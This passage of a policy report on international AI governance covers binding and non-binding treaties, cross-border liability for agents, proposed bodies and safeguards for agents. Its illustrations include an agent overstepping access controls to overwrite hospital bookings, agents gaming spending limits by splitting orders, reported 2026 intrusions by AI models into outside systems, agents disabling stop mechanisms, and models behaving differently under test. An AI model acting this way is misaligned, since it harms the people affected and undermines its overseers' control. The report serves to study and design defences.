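| Text | What it asks for | Does it bind? | How compliance is reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | AI that respects human rights and is transparent, secure and safe, with someone accountable for it | No | The OECD tracks governments' policies, and companies need not report |
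| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Human oversight, privacy, fairness and assessment of ethical effects | No | Governments report periodically to UNESCO |
| G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct (2023) | Developers of advanced AI should find and reduce risks, and disclose what their systems can and can't do | No | Companies may publish answers to an OECD questionnaire |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with remedies and risk management | Yes, for its parties once in force | Parties will report to a conference of the parties |

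A company that reports under the Hiroshima Code writes its own answers. These may be candid and useful, but the hospital buying a scheduler would have no independent reason to believe them.

The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, calls its AI convention the first legally binding treaty of its kind. The convention requires parties to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, and it includes rules on transparency and oversight. Countries outside Europe can join.

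The Council of Europe's AI convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. China had not signed. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

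Even then, parties will be able to choose whether to apply the convention's main duties directly to private companies or address the risks by other means. Norway has promised to apply the duties, and the EU will do so through its own AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". A company could therefore face quite different demands in two countries that have both ratified the convention.

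### One agent, three countries

Suppose a company in country A arranges medical treatment abroad, using an agent built on a model from a developer in country B. A customer wants an earlier operation at a public hospital in country C. The hospital's booking system blocks part of its calendar. Although nobody told the agent to break in, it gets around the block and overwrites other patients' bookings. The hospital shuts the system down for two days and cancels dozens of operations.

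| Rule | Who might answer | What the claimant must prove | Where the claim stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility for the intrusion | Country A | The company acted for A's government | Attribution, since the government was not involved |
| Duty to prevent harm abroad | Country A, perhaps B | The government knew or should have known of the risk and did too little | Foreseeability, and no agreed standard of care for agents |
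| Human rights treaties | Country C, arguably also A and B | A government failed to protect patients' rights | Jurisdiction, if the claim is against A or B |
| UN Guiding Principles and Hiroshima Code | The company and the developer | One of them ignored risks it should have looked for | Neither text provides a binding remedy |
| National liability law | The company, perhaps the developer | Fault or a defect, depending on the country, and a causal link to the loss | Jurisdiction and evidence |

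The OECD and UNESCO texts would give the hospital no claim. Country C's government would do best to rely on A's duty to prevent harm. It could ask whether A had any rules on what companies' agents may access, and whether A had ignored earlier complaints. If both governments accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the court could decide. If A refused, C could protest or impose countermeasures, though countermeasures would be a considerable step in response to two days of cancelled operations.

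A claim against B would also have to establish causation. The International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which means that the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, which means that the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The hospital's bookings would have been safe without B's model, but B could reply that the company in A chose the agent's tools and permissions. That reply would be weaker if tests had shown that the model tended to get around access controls, and if B's government knew or should have known about those tests.

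The hospital would probably sue the company in country A. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an open American model and the chatbot gives patients bad information. The firm's liability at home may be relatively clear, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. Our hospital is worse off because even the company that ran the agent is abroad.

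The hospital must find a court that will take the case, and that court must decide which country's law applies. Courts often choose the law of the place where the damage occurred, which would favour the hospital. Even if it won, the hospital might have to persuade a court in A to enforce the judgment. Tran adds that countries differ widely in how they calculate compensation and in how well their courts work. Questions about jurisdiction and applicable law arise even in small disputes. They arose when an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, though his claim did not go ahead.

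Evidence may be the hardest part. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists questions that the law must be able to answer for every act of an agent, including which legal person the agent was acting for, whether that person had authority to do the act, and whether one agent had passed authority to another. The paper finds that existing technical protocols and legal processes can't answer them as fast as agents act. In our case, the hospital's server log might show only that somebody changed the bookings. The company has the agent's log, if it kept one, and the developer may have a record of what the model produced.

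Courts can compensate for some of this. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges relied on inference because Albania controlled the place where the evidence was. Inference helps less when a private company holds the records, since its government may never have seen them. Tran notes that the EU has revised its product liability rules partly because people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in proving their case. The High Commissioner wants states to stop excessive trade-secret claims from blocking access to justice, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from the Indian research centre CeRAI, proposes building provenance records into agents from the start. This proposal looks the most useful of the three for the hospital, because a court order to disclose a log achieves nothing if the log doesn't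 exist.

### How far the old rules reach

Critics of relying on existing law say that it applies to states but hardly to companies, and that the principles cannot be enforced. The Partnership on AI largely accepts the facts behind this criticism. Just Security's summary acknowledges that companies' human rights commitments are voluntary, that there is no central enforcement and that political divisions often prevent the Security Council from acting. García Salamanca finds the same weakness in the High Commissioner's report, which advises governments but proposes no binding way to deal with those that lack the will or skill to act.

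*Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* argues that the patchwork of standards and frameworks can itself create or worsen cross-border harm. In our case, the company might comply with all of A's rules, which don't cover foreign booking systems, while C's rules don't apply to it at all. Oweke, the paper's author, considers whether the UN could coordinate the standards and frameworks. Other proposals for new institutions stem from similar concerns.

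Defenders can reply that international law was meant to govern companies through states rather than directly. A state's duties to prevent harm and protect rights are largely duties to make and enforce domestic laws that bind companies. ReliefWeb reports that the UN's Working Group on Business and Human Rights sees states moving from voluntary guidelines towards binding legislation, but considers the results fragmented and short of universal standards.

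Courts can also apply existing law. In May 2026, Singapore's IMDA published a discussion paper on legal responsibility for agents. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of leading practitioners and academics, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* describes both. The UK statement does not bind judges, and the Singaporean paper reached no firm conclusions, so a company could not yet use either to work out what a given accident would cost it.

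Existing complaint bodies offer another route. Governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies run national contact points, which take complaints about companies and try to mediate. A contact point in country A might get the company to apologise, change its agent's permissions and perhaps pay something. It could not order any of this, and a company with no reputation to protect might not attend. UN committees can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted the procedure.

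Dias is right that existing law applies to agents, but the hospital would rely mostly on the national law of A and C. International law helps mainly by giving C grounds for complaint if A lacks the relevant law or doesn't enforce it. Those grounds are more useful to a country with experienced lawyers and some leverage over A than to a poor country with neither. Even if C had a strong complaint, a court would still have to decide what reasonable care means for an agent. None of the rules discussed here specifies which tests an agent must pass or who should check the results, so the court would have to look at technical standards and what careful companies do.

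## What new international bodies are being built or proposed?

No international body can inspect an AI developer, tell it which tests to run or stop it from releasing a model. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, and some countries' testing institutes have formed a network, but these bodies can only inform governments. In the autumn of 2026, political leaders asked three times for something stronger. At the UN General Assembly meetings that September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

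### The panel, the Dialogue and the institutes

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, and all serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. In July, it reported that methods for evaluating AI are underdeveloped and that the institutions needed for independent assessment are "embryonic". Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can't tell governments what to do about these problems. It also can't make a company open its records.

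The panel worries that by the time policymakers have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it. It plans to update its findings during the year and publish shorter briefs between reports. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that one of these briefs, on AI safety and the loss of human control, came out in September. Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to share their expertise with the panel, though they are free to decline.

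The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all UN members can discuss AI. Companies and researchers can also take part. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue can't adopt binding rules, and neither it nor the panel deals with military AI. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work towards a roadmap that includes a common framework, developed with the panel's help, for testing frontier models. The framework would be useful, but helping to develop it would stretch the panel's mandate, because choosing which tests count comes close to prescribing policy.

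The institutes' network grew out of agreements between pairs of countries. Britain and the United States signed the first in April 2024, promising joint exercises and shared evaluation data, and Singapore signed one with Britain that November, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The United States launched the network the same month with ten founding members, which did not include China. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its members compare methods and run some tests together, but membership does not give an institute the right to see a company's unreleased model.

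Governments are still adding bilateral agreements. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs lists a joint statement with Singapore on foreign policy in the age of AI, dated 13 October 2026. A month later, the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced closer cooperation in areas including AI security and international governance.

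### Three requests in nine weeks

The three requests of the autumn overlap a good deal, but they come from different people and differ in how much they ask for.

| | September Call | Paris Call | Bridgetown request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Who made it | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries and ten companies, with others joining later | The UN Secretary-General |
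| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluators | A common framework, with independent evaluation "where appropriate" | A shared testing regime |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Governments and companies share timely information | Openness about serious incidents and near misses |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None, though signatories may explore a mechanism for cooperation on incidents | Independent oversight, in a form still to be decided |
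| Deadline | None | None | One year |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN's headquarters. The 22 leaders who signed it include those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and they refer to the year's intrusions by AI systems. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

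The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, which should include mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share incident reports and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

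The first request is odd because only a government can make a test mandatory for a company; the company itself can only require it of its own staff. Each of the 20 governments could impose such a rule at home, but the Call doesn't commit them to it. It also doesn't specify where the thresholds for the new institution should lie.

Companies are among the signatories of President Macron's Paris Call. The French presidency presents this as a first, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), although AI companies had already made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which the Paris text mentions. In the full text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control,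 including during training and internal use. The second promise is valuable because several of the year's intrusions happened before the models were on sale.

The developers' promise on outside testing is weaker. They will support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that allows little outside testing today could argue that it already complies. All the signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this will have little effect in countries that have no such standards.

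The provisions on results and incidents could help countries that lack their own testing institutes. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage abroad. The text calls for timely information about incidents but sets no deadline. OpenAI, which signed, had taken twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, and it is unclear whether another such delay would break the promise.

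*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks enforcement power. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Google and Meta, whose models had also entered outside systems, did not sign.

The list of signatories has kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but not the Japanese company Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI company leaders. The wording also varies slightly. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification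 among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

Guterres made his request that day at a summit in Bridgetown, which he hosted with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. He wants a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" with independent and credible oversight, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Governments could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

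Gill said before the summit that the UN framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety arrangements, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. Many of these countries have little to build on. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI processors and called for more investment in the global South.

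The one-year deadline is not binding. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and UN members had not chosen his successor when he spoke (allAfrica, 2026). In 2025, *Red lines*, signed by scientists and public figures, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of things AI must never do. The proposal also called for verification that auditors could check and an independent oversight body, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. With less than a month left, governments have reached no such agreement.

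### What could a new body do?

A new institution could take several forms, and each would help in a different way. In the earlier case, a company in country A has an agent, built on a model from country B, that overwrites bookings at a hospital in country C.

| Design | What it could do in the hospital's case | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publish evidence that agents get around access controls, so that A and B can't call the risk unforeseeable | Researchers' time and access to evidence |
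| Standards body | Define a test for this behaviour and a time limit for reporting intrusions | Agreement on methods, and national laws that adopt them |
| Inspectorate | Check the developer's tests in B, and examine its records after the intrusion | B's consent, a right of entry and something definite to measure |
| Club of willing states | Keep the agent out of members' markets unless an independent evaluator has tested the model | Many customers, and members prepared to go without the product |

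A panel is the easiest to set up because no government gives up any power, and the UN already has one. A standards body would go further. In aviation, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization adopts safety standards that governments put into national law, and it audits how well they do so. An equivalent for AI would give the court in our case a definite standard for what a careful company does. Standards for testing models would have to wait for better methods, but the body could start with incident reporting, because defining a serious intrusion and giving companies, say, 72 hours to report it takes no new science.

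A club could serve at least two purposes. One is to use its members' power as customers, as Macron proposes in wanting companies to accept the Paris principles as a condition of access to markets, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Another is to build frontier models together, as *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), a proposal from the University of Oxford, recommends. It argues that Europe and other "bridge powers" between the United States and China could probably pool enough computing power to produce such models within a few years, though they would have to invest much more to keep up. Talent may be less of a problem, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

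A club with its own model would depend less on American and Chinese companies, so its threats to exclude their products would be more believable. It would also be competing in the AI race, with the same reasons to hurry as the others. Its members would need someone outside the club to check its model.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. A government declares its material and sites, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. If the declaration doesn't match what they find, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council.

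Some of the IAEA's approach could work for AI. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and most of that computing power is in the United States and China. Inspectors could in principle count the chips and check what they were used for. Mistrust between the two countries does not necessarily rule this out, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA when it began in 1957. The agency also helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and energy, and the countries at Bridgetown wanted a similar combination of safety and access for AI.

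The first difficulty is measurement. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. No such figure exists for AI. An inspector could measure how much computing went into training a model, but that is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The UN panel considers the methods for testing capabilities immature, and a model that detects a test might behave differently during it.

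Copying is an even bigger problem. Copying a model, unlike taking plutonium from a store, leaves the original intact, and thousands of people may download an open-weight model within days of its publication. The Paris signatories acknowledge that users can remove the safeguards from such models. An inspectorate could monitor a developer's training and testing, which would have covered most of the incidents of 2026. But it could not track every copy after release, and the same copy can be used to book appointments or to break into a server.

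The nuclear precedent is also politically awkward, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the full inspections that other members must accept. An AI treaty on the same pattern would exempt the United States and China, and send inspectors to countries that have few frontier models.

### What governments and companies want

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later, President Trump hosted American executives who accepted a voluntary code on AI safety, as HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports.

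The United States has still taken part in the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussion, and Gill expected a senior American diplomat to attend the Bridgetown summit. On 20 September, the day before the September Call, American and Chinese leaders promised each other further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The American government seems more willing to deal directly with China than to hand powers to a UN body.

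China says it wants the UN at the centre of global AI governance. It published a governance plan in 2025 and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) also argue for a UN-centred system in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, which is based in China. They say that countries leave less room for cooperation when they use export controls for strategic advantage. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but it makes a similar complaint in its dispute with the United States over chips. China was absent from the September Call at its launch, even though the signatories wanted to explore an institution through the UN, and it did not sign the Paris Call either.

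Countries in between have more to gain from common rules because they can't easily impose their own. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because AI's risks cross borders and safeguards therefore require international cooperation. Britain plans to make AI a priority of its 2027 G20 presidency and wants to use the role to advance international standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favours more technical exchanges on risk but says countries may oversee models differently. Mottley wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. It would be hard for a single body to satisfy both Japan's wish for flexibility and Norway's for an inspectorate.

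The companies disagree about how fast to develop AI. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press ahead. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at Bridgetown that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but he wanted the technology to spread faster, especially in the global South. Signing the Paris Call is weak evidence that a company wants binding rules, since the commitments have no deadlines.

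### Does the United States have to go first?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, thinks an international framework for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). A foreign inspector would need an American law to gain access to an American developer, and without a national system the American government would have no tested method to offer other countries.

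David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, suggests that mid-sized countries and California could persuade the largest companies to follow the September Call by pooling their economic influence. Finland's deputy foreign minister, Pasi Rajala, also thinks California could play an important part by working with small nations. A developer that needed the same independent evaluation to sell in Canada, Germany and California would probably have it done once and use the result everywhere.

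OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate the companies as well as the products they sell there. In September, its governor signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of evaluators. California has also aligned the timing of its rules on watermarks for AI-generated content with the EU's. This suggests a practical way for American states, which can't make treaties, to cooperate with other governments by passing matching laws, although Congress could still override them.

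The plan works only if members are willing to do without the model of any developer that refuses the evaluation, which might mean a hospital in a small member country losing its AI scheduler. Ordinary conditions of sale would also have applied too late to prevent the July intrusions, which happened while the agents were still in testing and some of their models were unreleased. To cover such cases, the group would have to set conditions on how developers train and test their models, and compliance with these is harder to check from abroad. California could help if its laws gave evaluators a right of entry.

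O'Shaughnessy's objection is therefore strongest against an inspectorate and weaker against common standards and incident reports, which a group of countries could require from any company that sells to them. Congress may yet remove the obstacle. The Frontier Act, a bill with some support in both parties, would put testing requirements into federal law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House of Representatives' AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September.

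Others doubt that governments should spend time on a new institution. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and thinks prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour. Governments could enforce existing laws while they negotiate. But laws against hacking often require intent, which would be hard to prove in a case like the Medicare intrusion.

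## What safeguards do the frameworks for agents ask for?

In 2026, government agencies and researchers published a good deal of practical advice on using agents carefully, and most of it recommends the same few safeguards. An agent should have its own identity and only the access it needs. A person should approve anything serious or irreversible. The organisation should keep a log that links each action to a person, and it should be able to stop the agent. Organisations can adopt these safeguards without waiting for a treaty. The advice isn't binding, but a court could use it as a guide when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

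### Where the advice comes from

IMDA's framework for agents came first. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry announcement, says Singapore launched it in Davos on 22 January and calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those using agents built by others. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

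The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more cautious. The centre wrote it with two American agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler change, such as dropping a pointless process, would work instead. A hospital that followed this advice strictly could hardly use agents to handle patients' bookings.

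The American effort is so far more a programme of work than a list of safeguards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which the US standards agency started in February, has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on how agents prove their identity. NIST also says the initiative should cement American dominance in the technology, a goal that may discourage other countries from adopting the results.

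*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the widest survey, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles and divides the work under each among developers, deployers and others such as cloud platforms. The contributors found the principles by comparing official documents from Singapore, China, the United States and the EU with what companies say they have built. This is a good way to find agreement, but it can't show how well a safeguard works, and the contributors call their findings exploratory.

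### Permissions and identity

Least privilege means giving an agent the minimum access it needs for its current task. Ordinary computer security uses the same principle, but there an administrator can often set a program's permissions just once. An agent's task keeps changing, so Google wants its permissions to change too. To move an eye appointment, the hospital's scheduler needs write access to the eye clinic's calendar for a minute or so, and no access to any other calendar. OpenAI adds that some actions should never be available to an agent.

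The software that controls access should check permissions at every action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a customer-service agent that checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, the agent still relies on the start-up check, so the attacker can reach customers' accounts.

Permissions also achieve little if an agent can get around them, so developers often run agents in a sandbox. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to isolate both files and the network. Without file isolation, an agent could alter sensitive system files, and without network isolation, it could send data out. If either were missing, a compromised agent could use that gap to escape the other restriction. This year's intrusions by Claude models happened after a mistake left a test environment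 connected to the internet.

An agent that uses an employee's login looks like the employee in every record. The six cyber agencies therefore want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. The agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the system that receives them checks the signature against a register of approved agents and refuses any agent that isn't listed. The OpenID Foundation, which works on login standards, wants an agent's credentials to show who the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do.

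Attackers can steal keys and credentials, especially if several agents share them or they stay the same for months. The agencies recommend issuing credentials that expire when a job is finished and requiring fresh proof of identity before every privileged action. Short-lived credentials suit agents particularly well because an agent may exist for only a few minutes. Google's cloud service also ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, so they don't work elsewhere.

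Some agents can already identify themselves to the websites they visit. ChatGPT's agent signs every request it sends to a website, so the site can verify that the request came from that agent. The signature alone doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent.

### Approval, logs and a way to stop

IMDA wants a person to approve an agent's action when the stakes are high, when the agent can't undo the action, when its behaviour is unusual, or when the user has asked to be consulted. The cyber agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

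The agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. This would save staff time, but approvals from agents that share a model are hardly independent.

A useful log records the agent's instructions, each tool it called, what it asked the tool to do, what happened and who authorised the task. The agent should not be able to change the log. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and delete the firewall logs. The agent has broad access to the company's devices, so it does both. The agencies want the system to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework goes further and ties every action to a cryptographic chain of evidence. Typically, each entry in such a chain contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the links that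 follow.

Even an accurate log can be hard to use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents' logs are often enormous and repetitive. Logs may also contain passwords or patients' details, which makes them worth stealing. Casper and Mindermann cite research by Anthropic in which models' written reasoning did not always match the reasoning behind their answers. Investigators should therefore trust the record of an agent's actions more than the agent's explanation of them.

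The mechanism that stops an agent has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent might disable it. After publishing its framework, IMDA applied it to the consumer agent OpenClaw and recommended running the stop mechanism on a separate control system. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system forbid agents from disabling the "back" key or the function that closes a program.

Stopping an agent abruptly can also do harm. If the scheduler has cancelled an old appointment but not yet booked the new one, the patient is left with neither. IBM proposes a gradual response that first slows the agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions into bundles that an operator can reverse as a unit. The hospital could then restore the old appointment in one step.

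### A purchasing agent

To show how these safeguards can fail, the six cyber agencies describe an organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, including the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because everything happens under a trusted identity. Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy.

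Suppose our hospital wants an agent to reorder gloves, syringes and dressings. The agent can read stock levels and price lists and place orders, but it can't edit contracts or suppliers' bank details. Without approval, it can spend up to £2,000 per order, £3,000 a day with any one supplier and £20,000 a week in total. The purchasing manager has to approve any order that would exceed these limits or is from a new supplier.

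One morning the gloves run low, and the agent finds some for £1,800 from an approved supplier. It signs a request and sends it to the hospital's payment system, which is ordinary software with fixed rules. The payment system finds the agent on the register, checks the limits and issues a credential that expires after ten minutes and allows a single payment of up to £1,800 to that supplier. The agent then places the order without anyone approving it individually. The log records the stock level, the price, the credential and the name of the manager who authorised routine purchases and is responsible for this one.

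Next, the agent needs £7,400 worth of dressings. If it has learned that small orders go through faster, it may split the purchase into four orders of £1,850. The agencies call this specification gaming, meeting a goal as written while defeating its purpose. The first order goes through. The second would bring the day's spending with that supplier to £3,700, so the payment system sends it to the manager. The agent could still place one order a day for four days, and the hospital would probably notice only if somebody searched the log for such patterns.

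The limits also help if someone deceives the agent, because the payment system enforces them. A forged email might ask the agent to pay a supplier's invoices into a new account, but the agent can't change the account. Someone who stole the glove credential would have ten minutes to spend £1,800 with the hospital's own supplier. Someone who hijacked the whole agent could spend £20,000 in a week before needing approval, mostly on supplies that the hospital might be able to return.

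An auditor could check each safeguard separately:

| Safeguard | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Compare the agent's actual access with the written list, then have a test copy try to edit a contract |
| Spending limits | Submit test orders of £1,999 and £2,001, and a series that together exceeds the daily limit |
| Identity | Compare the register with the agents that are running, and send a request from an unregistered one |
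| Credentials | Try to use one after ten minutes, or with a different supplier |
| Approval | Slip a few obviously wrong orders into the manager's queue and see whether they get through |
| Log | Pick 25 payments from the bank statement and trace each to a request and a responsible person |
| Stop mechanism | Stop the agent halfway through a test order, time it, and see what happens to the order |

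The auditor starts with the bank statement because an auditor who started with the log would never find a payment missing from it. Most of these checks are cheap, and none requires access to the underlying model. They can show that the controls work as the hospital describes them, but they reveal little about whether the agent buys good gloves at a fair price.

### Infrastructure outside the agent

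The hospital can set up all of this by itself, but it can't make a stranger's agent identify itself or force a supplier to take back an order. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as on training drivers. They propose shared systems that would attribute agents' actions to somebody, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm.

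| Proposal | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Link an agent to a person or company that can answer for it | It reduces anonymity, which can put people such as whistleblowers at risk |
| Certification | Let others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use | Nobody may be able to verify some claims, and certifiers can be careless |
| Agent IDs | Give each running copy of an agent an identifier | Others have to recognise the IDs, and thieves may steal them |
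| Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from people's, so that a service can close one and keep the other open | Agents may go on using the channels meant for people |
| Incident reporting | Let people and other agents report harm | False reports could swamp the system |
| Rollbacks | Void or undo what an agent did | Some harm is permanent, and users may become careless |

They also discuss oversight layers, which are monitoring systems that let a person step in, along with ways for agents to communicate and make binding commitments. For example, an agent could put a payment in escrow until the goods arrive.

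Any service can record an agent's ID, like a car's number plate, while the identity bound to it can stay private. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an earlier paper also led by Chan, explains why IDs would help when an agent malfunctions across many platforms at once. One service can revoke the agent's access or block its internet address, but the agent can continue on other platforms. If every service saw the same ID for the agent, they could all flag it.

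July's intrusion at Hugging Face is a harder case for IDs. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI or ask it to intervene. An ID might have saved several days if OpenAI's network had attached it to everything the agents sent. But traffic that escapes from a test by an unexpected route may carry no ID, and criminals will leave theirs off on purpose. IDs are likely to work best with careful operators and with careless ones whose systems add them automatically.

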